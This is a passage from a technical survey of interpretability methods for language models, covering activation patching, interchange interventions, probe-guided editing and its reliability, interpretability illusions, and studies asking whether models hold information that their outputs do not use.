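The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The direct effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect comes from keeping "nurse" but giving the mediator the value it would have had for "man", which is what activation patching does.

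To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" before and after changing "she" to "he". In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so leaving them out made it easier for the ten to match the total.

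The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because effects in a nonlinear model needn't add up. Suppose two heads both carry the gender of the subject, and changing either one is enough to change the output by 1. The total effect is 1, but the indirect effect through the first head and the direct effect that bypasses it are also 1 each. If the output changes only when both heads change, the total effect is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero. A researcher who patches one head at a time here would conclude that neither matters, just as deleting one word at a time can hide the importance of redundant words.

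### Testing a whole algorithm

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes between the representations a model uses and the operations it performs on them. Researchers can study the operations with interchange interventions. They change the network as they would in activation patching, but also make the corresponding swap in a hypothesised algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

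For example, we might hypothesise that the small adding network described earlier, which takes the numbers i, j and k, first computes S = i + j, stores S in its first cell, and then adds k. We can test this by running the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replacing the value in its first cell with the value from a run on 4, 2 and 3, where S is 6. The hypothesised algorithm would output 6 + 3 = 9. The network still outputs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because its first cell has no effect on the output. This single interchange refutes the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis gave the right answer for every ordinary input.

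Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. They must also specify which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. In a language model, a variable is unlikely to have its own neuron, so distributed alignment search looks for a direction, or a set of directions, in the network's activations along which swaps produce the matching outputs.

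### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A swap is convincing only if it changes the targeted property thoroughly and leaves other properties unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* defines a measure of each and uses them to compare six editing methods on BERT. The test sentences come from a collection of more than a million drawn from Wikipedia. The targeted property is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), while the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys") should stay the same.

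The measures depend on validation probes, which are classifiers that read the altered state but play no part in editing it. The study used 40% of its sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the remaining 20% for testing. It also balanced the validation probes' training data so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent, because otherwise a probe might have used one noun to guess the number of the other. At the last layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

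The measures compare probability distributions by their total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

completeness of a swap = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

completeness of a removal = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · δ(P_after, P_uniform)

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before) / m

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

P is the validation probe's output for the targeted property, which has k possible values, and Q is its output for the other property. The goal of a swap is a probability of 1 for the new value, and the goal of a removal is equal probabilities for all k values. m is the largest distance Q could have moved, so selectivity runs from 0 to 1. C and S are the average completeness and selectivity.

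Suppose that after a swap the validation probes give "boy" a 90% probability of being plural, while the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 90% to 70%. Completeness is then 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78, and reliability, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.83. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low. An edit that left every state unchanged would be perfectly selective, so an ordinary average could give it a score of 0.5, but its harmonic mean would be 0.

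The table gives the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. RLACE is another linear removal method.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Non-linear swap | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear swap | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Non-linear swap | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
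| INLP | Linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

For AlterRep, the harmonic mean is 2 × 1.000 × 0.716 / 1.716 = 0.835. No method was reliable at every layer. The three non-linear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective.

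A weak result from a linear edit to a middle layer of BERT may therefore be due to the editing method rather than the model. The paper suggests, but doesn't claim to show, that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers.

The gap between INLP and AlterRep is surprising because both use the same classifiers. According to the paper, the problem is the idea of removal itself, because no real sentence shows what a successful removal should produce.

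However, part of the gap may come from the measure. Suppose a removal sends every state to the same point. All the information about grammatical number is gone, but a validation probe that wasn't trained on this point might assign a 90% probability to singular. Completeness would then be only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Amnesic probing instead checks removals by training a new probe on the altered states, and that probe would do no better than a constant guess. The new probe tests whether the information is still there, while the old one is a better guide to how a frozen model, which can't adapt to the edit, might respond to the altered state.

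The validation probes were also non-linear, whereas INLP and RLACE remove only linear information. With linear validation probes, both methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, though the ranking of methods at each layer stayed the same. The study didn't test LEACE, the removal method that disturbs the representations least.

The paper also reports that more reliable edits had larger effects on BERT's answers. Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep lowered this accuracy by nearly 100 points, so BERT almost always chose the wrong form, as it should if "plural" had replaced "singular". A perfect removal should instead leave BERT guessing between two verb forms, and such a guess is often right. A larger drop therefore doesn't by itself show that swapping works better than removal.

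Selectivity here covers only one other property, and about 83% of the test sentences had no such noun before the blank. An edit could have damaged BERT's information about tense or the identity of the subject without lowering its score.

### When a probe learns the wrong direction

Researchers worry most that these edits may not be selective, changing other properties besides the one being tested. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely partly on correlated properties even when it doesn't need them, so an edit guided by that probe changes those properties too.

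Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Consider four hypothetical states in which the first number is positive for a singular subject, and the second is positive for a singular neighbouring noun:

| Subject | Neighbouring noun | State |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | (1, 1) |
| Singular | Plural | (4, −1) |
| Plural | Singular | (−4, 1) |
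| Plural | Plural | (−1, −1) |

A classifier that uses only the first number gets all four states right, with a margin of 1. A classifier that adds the two numbers also gets all four right, with a margin of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second classifier, although the neighbouring noun adds nothing to its accuracy. Including the neighbour increases the margin because it agrees with the subject in the states closest to the boundary.

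Projecting out (1, 1), the direction this classifier finds, turns the first state into (0, 0), which erases the grammatical number of both nouns. It turns the second state into (2.5, −2.5), which changes the neighbour's value but still shows that the subject is singular.

Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in experiments where they applied INLP to trained classifiers that did not use the property being removed. The classifiers then either began to use the property or became less accurate at their task. As the correlation between the property and the task grew, INLP removed more of the information that the task needed, until the classifiers could only guess. Amnesic probing, which treats a fall in accuracy as evidence that a model uses a property, would have given the wrong result for these classifiers.

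*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* replies that earlier experiments showed these problems only for linear removal, and only where the goal was to stop a model from being retrained to use the property. Interpreting a finished model doesn't involve retraining it. The data for the probes that guided the paper's edits kept the natural correlation between the two nouns, yet AlterRep achieved perfect completeness with a selectivity of 0.72. The paper concludes that the most serious limitations generally affect removal, not swapping.

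This reply answers only part of the objection. The earlier experiments were indeed limited, but the theoretical argument also applies to a finished classifier that nobody retrains. The study's scores don't show that swapping avoids damage to correlated properties either, since INLP was slightly more selective than AlterRep, though it lacked completeness. AlterRep also inherits any mistake in the classifiers it shares with INLP. If it moves the state (1, 1) straight across the slanted boundary to (−1, −1), it makes both nouns plural. The better argument for swapping is that researchers can measure such damage, and it was moderate for the one property this study measured.

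### Effects that the edit creates

An edit can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the network computes three internal values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by the weights 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results to get x.

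The first value is "disconnected" because it has no effect on the output, though it varies with the input. The second is "dormant" because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the state that lies along it. For example, the network might be running on x = 1 while the patch comes from a run on x = 5.

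| What the patch replaces | Internal values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum of the first two values from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. This switches on the dormant value, and the output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the value that really carries the signal. Patching either of the first two values alone has no effect.

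Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in the smallest standard GPT-2 model. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to the store, John gives some milk to someone, and the text stops just before naming that person. "John" has already appeared twice, so the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of the network that processes each position separately, lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

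An MLP in this model computes 3,072 values, then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the larger space have no effect on later computation. Distributed alignment search found a direction in the layer-8 MLP that seemed to carry the position of the names. The researchers compared it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs up to that point.

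The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. When the reduction exceeds 100%, the model usually gives the wrong name the higher probability. The disconnected part of the residual-stream direction is the part the name-copying heads do not read.

| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
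| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire MLP state slightly strengthens the correct answer. The search could still find a direction with a stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a direction that works in that MLP can't represent information stored during training.

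Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts. A patch along one direction in an MLP could make a larger GPT-2 predict that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched the whole MLP state. They also showed that such patches are closely related to small edits to a layer's weights that change a fact. This could explain why these edits work even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

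In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that internal states naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of a representation may include such directions. To illustrate this, they test the copying network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal, by removing the disconnected part of its direction. The direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the new direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third value.

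This result depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a direction of length one. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. In this network, the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the three internal values would exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix values from different components.

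Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch along the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas their own searches in another model reached about 85%, so they interpret the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without reversing it. For a sentence with the average log-odds of 3.5, a reduction of 46.7% would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction even though the prediction stays the same.

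Much of the dispute is about what a patch is supposed to show. Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is a real fact about the network. It shows what could change the output, but a faithful explanation has to identify what did produce it. The most informative figures for this are the −8% for the entire MLP state and the result with random weights. The preference for the correct name doesn't fall when the MLP takes on all the values it would have had for the other sentence. The MLP could still contain two records of the names' positions that always cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible because their results suggest that every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

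Besides producing misleading results, patching can fail to detect components that a model uses. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence from McGrath and colleagues (2023) that some normally inactive components take over when an edit disables another. Patching a component that the model uses may then have little effect.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The searches described so far look for linear encodings. If a model encodes a variable non-linearly, as Othello-GPT seems to encode the colour of a disc, these searches could reject a correct hypothesis. The obvious remedy is to allow any mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables.

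Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. If such mappings are allowed, a perfect interchange score would show nothing about what the network computes.

The problem resembles the one with powerful probes. If every input produces a different internal state, a powerful mapping can identify the input from the state. It can then compute what the hypothesised algorithm would output after a swap, and produce a state that makes the rest of the network give that output, if such a state exists. The network then only outputs an answer that the mapping has already computed.

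Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Most published work allows only linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require linearity. Linear mappings may also be too restrictive in practice, because non-linear swaps were more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine layers of BERT. A claim that a model implements some algorithm therefore always depends on an assumption about how the model encodes information.

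Controls can reduce the problem but not solve it. If a mapping scores just as well on a network with random weights, or when a deliberately wrong algorithm replaces the hypothesized one, its success on the real network is not evidence for the hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks apply the same idea to probes.

### Editing without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid training a probe to guide the edit. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), uses the scores that the model itself gives to possible next words. For "The key ____ on the table", the model prefers "is", and the edit should make it prefer "are". HDMI repeatedly adjusts the internal state h to increase the difference between the two scores:

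L = score("are") − score("is")

h ← h + α∇L

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and α sets the size of each step. At the last layer, the gradient is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is". When the researchers only raised the score for the new word, without also lowering the score for the original word, completeness on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.74 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

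They measured reliability as in the BERT study, again at the last layer. These are the results on the Wikipedia sentences for Llama 3 and the much smaller Pythia 70M.

| Method | Llama 3: completeness | Llama 3: selectivity | Llama 3: reliability | Pythia 70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.488 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.609 |
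| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.610 |

HDMI also did well on most of a second set of grammatical tests. But on one test of sentences in which a word such as "what" stands for a missing phrase, its selectivity in Llama 3 was only 0.47, and FGSM was far more reliable (0.96 against HDMI's 0.63). On many of the other tests, almost every method had a selectivity of exactly 1. Those scores may mean little, because the property that was supposed to stay the same, the type of preposition near the verb, may hardly have varied from one test sentence to another.

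HDMI doesn't use a probe to guide its changes, so it can't follow a direction that a probe has learned by mistake. This removes one source of the damage that Kumar and colleagues describe, and researchers don't have to train a new classifier for each property. HDMI may still alter properties other than the intended one, because the model's own scores for "is" and "are" may also depend on correlated information.

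A more basic difficulty is that HDMI changes a model's internal state specifically to produce a chosen output. If a researcher adjusts a state until the model prefers "are", that preference is not evidence that the model uses the number of the subject. The same procedure could make the model prefer "banana", which would not show that it had been using a representation of bananas.

The validation probes provide some independent evidence, since they classify the subject as plural after the edit. But the last layer's state also encodes the verb the model is about to produce, and in these sentences a plural verb goes with a plural subject, so the probes may be detecting the verb instead. A stronger test would edit an earlier layer to favour "are" over "is" and then check outputs the edit did not target, such as whether the model later refers to the subject as "they" when no verb in the text reveals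 its number.

Khorasani and colleagues come close to such a test with a version of HDMI for editing longer texts. They changed "the boy with the red shirt took his own bag" so that the model wrote "her own bag", and the model began the next sentence with "She". They take this as a sign that the edit changed the gender encoded in the internal state. But although the subject was still "the boy", the text already contained "her", so the model could have taken the gender from that word.

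## Do large language models hold information that they do not use?

The clearest cases of unused information so far come from a recurrent network, tiny transformers and BERT. Three small studies from 2026 cover larger models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, but only ones whose weights anyone can download. The researchers found information that a probe reads easily but that has little measurable effect on the output. None of the three studies shows that a model never uses such information, which is much harder to show.

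### A truth probe taken apart

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can involve many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite hidden states in more readable units. It approximates each state h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ + b

Researchers call each direction dᵢ a feature. Its activation fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary has more features than h has numbers, but on any text most activations are zero. Researchers can therefore often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

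Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to take apart a probe for truth. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly, then showed it statements about cities, chemical symbols and similar facts, which it had to label "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

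A linear probe with weights w gives a state h the score w·h, so the autoencoder splits the score into one term for each feature, fᵢ(w·dᵢ). The researchers ranked the features in two ways: by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and by how much a slight change in the feature's activation would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give less than one.

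Next they deleted features from the hidden state by subtracting fᵢdᵢ and counted how many answers flipped. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The table gives averages over five repeats of a wider comparison.

| What the researchers deleted | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
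|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as deleting the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Deleting the aligned features also removed more of the hidden state (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%), so the size of the deletion doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped.

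Deleting the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers (first row), so the model does use what the probe reads. However, a probe can find a direction that affects behaviour while giving its largest weights to features that contribute little to the effect. Taking activation into account recovered nearly all of the effect, so the problem is mostly with judging a feature's importance by its weight alone.

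The task was also a weak test of whether Gemma uses truth. Before any deletion, Gemma answered "True" to 710 of 800 sampled statements. If about half of the statements were true, whether a statement was true can have made only a modest difference to the answer. Deleting shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and Tiwari and colleagues treat this imbalance as evidence of a causal role. But only 90 answers were "False" to begin with, so the flip rates were 12% and 4%, a smaller contrast than between the raw counts. The study covers one layer of one model, and the autoencoder's reconstruction misses about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states.

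In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report similar results from a broader survey of features in the same family of models. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and scored how well each feature matched the words that activate it and how strongly amplifying it promoted related words in the output. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair, although the words that activated it were unrelated to hair. Features that reflect the input were mostly in early layers, and those that affect the output were mostly in late ones. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering (pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept) two to three times as effective.

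### A map of opinion that barely affects the answers

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents by describing a person in the prompt and asking how that person would answer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked whether Mistral-7B holds accurate information about how demographic groups differ, and whether its answers depend on that information.

Robbani used Pew Research Center surveys to measure the real differences between 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. The distance between two groups is the average difference between their answers, measured by what share of one group's answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other's. Robbani also measured the distance between the vectors that Mistral computes from descriptions of the two groups. If both sets of distances rank the pairs similarly,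 the model's internal arrangement of the groups resembles the real one.

Robbani checked 1,089 places in the network. With so many candidates, some would match the surveys by luck, so Robbani chose the best place using part of the data and scored it on the rest. The rank correlation reached 0.63 for age combined with party and for education combined with income. For race combined with religion, it was at best 0.32. Some of the match comes from the wording, because similar groups have similar names. However, for five of the six combinations, most of the correlation at one attention head remained after a correction for this.

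To test use, Robbani swapped the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the prediction came to the right group:

gain = D(p̂_A, p_B) − D(p̂_B, p_B)

Here p_B is group B's real answers, p̂_A and p̂_B are the model's predictions when the prompt describes group A or group B, and D is the distance between two sets of answers. The average gain was about 0.004, while the predictions were wrong by about 0.37, so naming the right group removed less than 2% of the error. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, it removed 3.9%. On one question, two age groups' real answers differed by 11 points, but the model predicted a difference of 1.7 points.

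Robbani used activation patching to replace the outputs of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 at the position of the identity words. The patch had a clear effect for race combined with political ideology, where the internal map was among the least accurate, producing 42% of the effect of a full swap in the prompt. For education and income, where the map was good, patching had no clear effect at any layer. Each combination had only 12 pairs of groups, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects.

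Robbani's follow-up suggests that the map may not contain what the task requires, which makes it doubtful that Mistral knows how groups differ but does not use that knowledge.

Robbani trained a probe on the attention head with the most consistent map to predict each group's answers. For age and party, the model's own predictions were off by 0.300 and the best probe's by 0.211. An average of the real answers of all the other groups, which uses no information about the group being predicted, was off by only 0.133. On single questions, neither the probe nor the model ranked the groups much better than chance.

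The map correlates with averages over as many as 300 questions. It can reflect that young Democrats resemble older Democrats more than they resemble Republicans, without containing what any of these groups think about a particular policy. Mistral may therefore be unable to get better answers from the map, rather than having those answers and not using them. Robbani also measured the map on prompts that contained only the identity. When a survey question followed the identity, the map was weaker for five of the six combinations.

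### Readable from step 1,000

Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models through training to see whether information becomes usable some time after it becomes readable. The Pythia models suit this because their developers released copies from many stages of training. Xun tested six model sizes at eight stages, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of simple tasks with known right answers.

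A linear probe read the target from the hidden state almost perfectly at every model size and stage, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' own answers came to reflect the target much more slowly. In the largest model, the score for the right answer separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.52 at the start, barely better than guessing, and 0.91 at the end.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured the change in the score of the right answer relative to its closest rival. Edits of the same size in random directions served as the control:

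z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, z was between −2 and 2, which Xun counts as no effect. Four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it less likely. The one positive result, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, about two of the 48 results would still fall outside −2 to 2.

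These results are weaker evidence for the two largest models. Xun reports a noise floor for each model size, which is the typical effect of a random edit. It was 0.029 for the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 for the one with 12 billion, but the largest effect of the probe's direction in the study was 0.016. Xun treats a test as unresolved if its effect is below the noise floor, so all 16 results for these two models are unresolved, including the single positive one.

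### What a null result shows

By the end of training, the scores of the largest Pythia model's answers separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.91, so the model must have been using some information about the target. Yet adding the probe's direction made no detectable difference. At that stage, the null result is therefore evidence about the direction and can't mean that the information was unused. Xun accordingly describes the experiment as a test of the assumption "that a direction good for reading is good for writing".

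The assumption can fail when a probe cancels out noise. Suppose one number in a hidden state holds a signal plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). When the signal changes, only the first number changes. But moving the hidden state along the probe's direction also lowers the second number.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a related problem. Consider a probe that predicts a number, and measure the hidden states along directions that don't correlate with one another. The probe's weight on each direction is then

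weight = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, v is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. In an invented example, one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.4 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the states hardly vary. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.001.

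They tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Earlier work had shown that some direction in this model does affect the year it gives, so if the probe's direction had no effect, the probe would have picked the wrong one. They took the model's hidden state for one person, copied the part along the chosen direction into the hidden state for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The table compares a probe with no penalty, a probe with the penalty that worked best, and a direction found by distributed alignment search, which optimises the effect of the swap directly.

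| Direction | Variation in birth year explained | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | 13.7 |
| Probe without penalty | 93% | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 75% | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 31% | 6.4 |

The probe that read the birth year best had no effect. Anyone who had tested only that probe would have concluded that the model doesn't use the information. Its score of 93% is inflated, because Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same examples. With 4,096 numbers in each state and 8,000 examples, a probe would explain about half of the variation even in random data. But they found the same result in a toy transformer for which they used every possible input up to a fixed length, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

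Even a well-chosen direction can fail if researchers use the same one for every input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* built a separate direction for each question from the model's hidden states during written-out reasoning. When Llama 3.1 answered without reasoning, rotating a single hidden state towards the question's direction raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. Using the average of these directions over a task left accuracy at 46%, which shows that an average can hide large effects for individual questions. The 85% doesn't show that the model already knew the answers, because the researchers used the right answers to choose which states went into each direction.

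This may help to explain a failure in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), where a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct. None of the seven ways of turning that signal into a direction made answers to new questions more accurate, though the tests were small. A simpler explanation is that an easy question could produce both the signal and the right answer, in which case adding the signal to a hard question wouldn't help.

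An edit may also have little effect because it misses other components that can do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small, using prompts like the earlier one about Mary, John and the milk. Removing the attention heads that normally supply the right name lowered the model's preference for it only from 2.57 to 2.29, as backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Robbani patched one layer at a time, so copies of the identity in other layers could have hidden its effect in the same way.

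Probes are a poor guide to where a model uses information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could easily decode the count from the objects' positions, but patching those positions did not change the answer. Patching them in the middle layers did change it, although probes could decode little about the count there.

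A model may also use information on one task but not on another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the direction that separates text from images in models trained on both, then tested the models on text-only problems. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the removal hardly affected performance on questions about following directions on a grid, but it selectively impaired performance on questions about coloured objects. Testing only the grid questions would have produced a null result.

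Finally, the measurement may be too coarse. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the word with the highest score. If an edit lowers that score from 5 to 4 and the next-highest score is 3, the text stays the same. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports many effects of exactly zero for this reason, and warns that they are "not an equivalence result". To show that an effect is practically zero, researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then measure precisely enough to rule out anything larger, which a z-score between −2 and 2 does not do.

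Some null results give stronger evidence that a model holds information it does not use. In one experiment in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe accurately read OLMo-2-1B's estimate of a hidden variable, but replacing the entire hidden state failed to steer the output. A poorly chosen direction can't explain this failure, because the edit replaced the whole state. The same edit worked in other settings, which makes a fault in the method less likely. The output may still depend on copies of the estimate elsewhere in the network.

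### A probe direction that changes stories

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a probe direction that does change behaviour. They had four models write 500 stories each and used another language model to label the main events by type. One type was a social event, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. Probes could predict the type of the next event from the hidden state at the end of the current one.

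They then had OLMo-3.1-32B write new stories while they either added the direction for "the next event is social" to its hidden state at every word or subtracted it. The sizes of these pushes are in multiples of the hidden state's usual standard deviation along that direction, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Size of the push | Change in share of social events when added | When subtracted |
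|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 |

A random direction of the same size lowered the share of social events, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the increase. The same procedure failed in Gemma 4. At high strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced social events, and many of the stories degenerated. Gemma 4's probes were at least as good as OLMo's, so better decoding can't explain the difference between the two models.

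Jung and colleagues' experiment differed from Xun's in several ways that could matter. They pushed at every word instead of once, and measured a broad property of a whole story instead of the score of one answer. Their push was also far stronger relative to the natural variation. In the largest Pythia model at the end of training, Xun's standard push had a length of 1, less than half the usual size of the state's component along the probe's direction. But Xun tried a range of strengths and found no effect at any of them, so strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Jung and colleagues also chose OLMo for the main experiment after it responded in a pilot and Gemma did not.

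A push of 16 standard deviations takes the hidden state far outside its normal range. The result shows that the direction can influence the story, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that OLMo relies on the direction without the push. The push also changed the share of other types of event, and at the highest strength, 7 of the 100 stories written with the direction added contained no events.

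Removing something the model already computes is a better test of whether the model uses it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the text–image direction from Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on the grid questions and rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a matched model trained only on text, removing the same direction lowered accuracy on the grid questions by 2 points. The direction came from the difference between average text and image vectors, not from a probe's weights, so it avoids the problem of probes that cancel noise.

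### Larger studies

The most extensive evidence that models hold more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who someone married, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then defined how well a model knows a fact by how reliably some score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

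K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

They calculated K with scores based on the model's output, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it true when asked. They also calculated it with a probe on the hidden states. K was higher with the probe for every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

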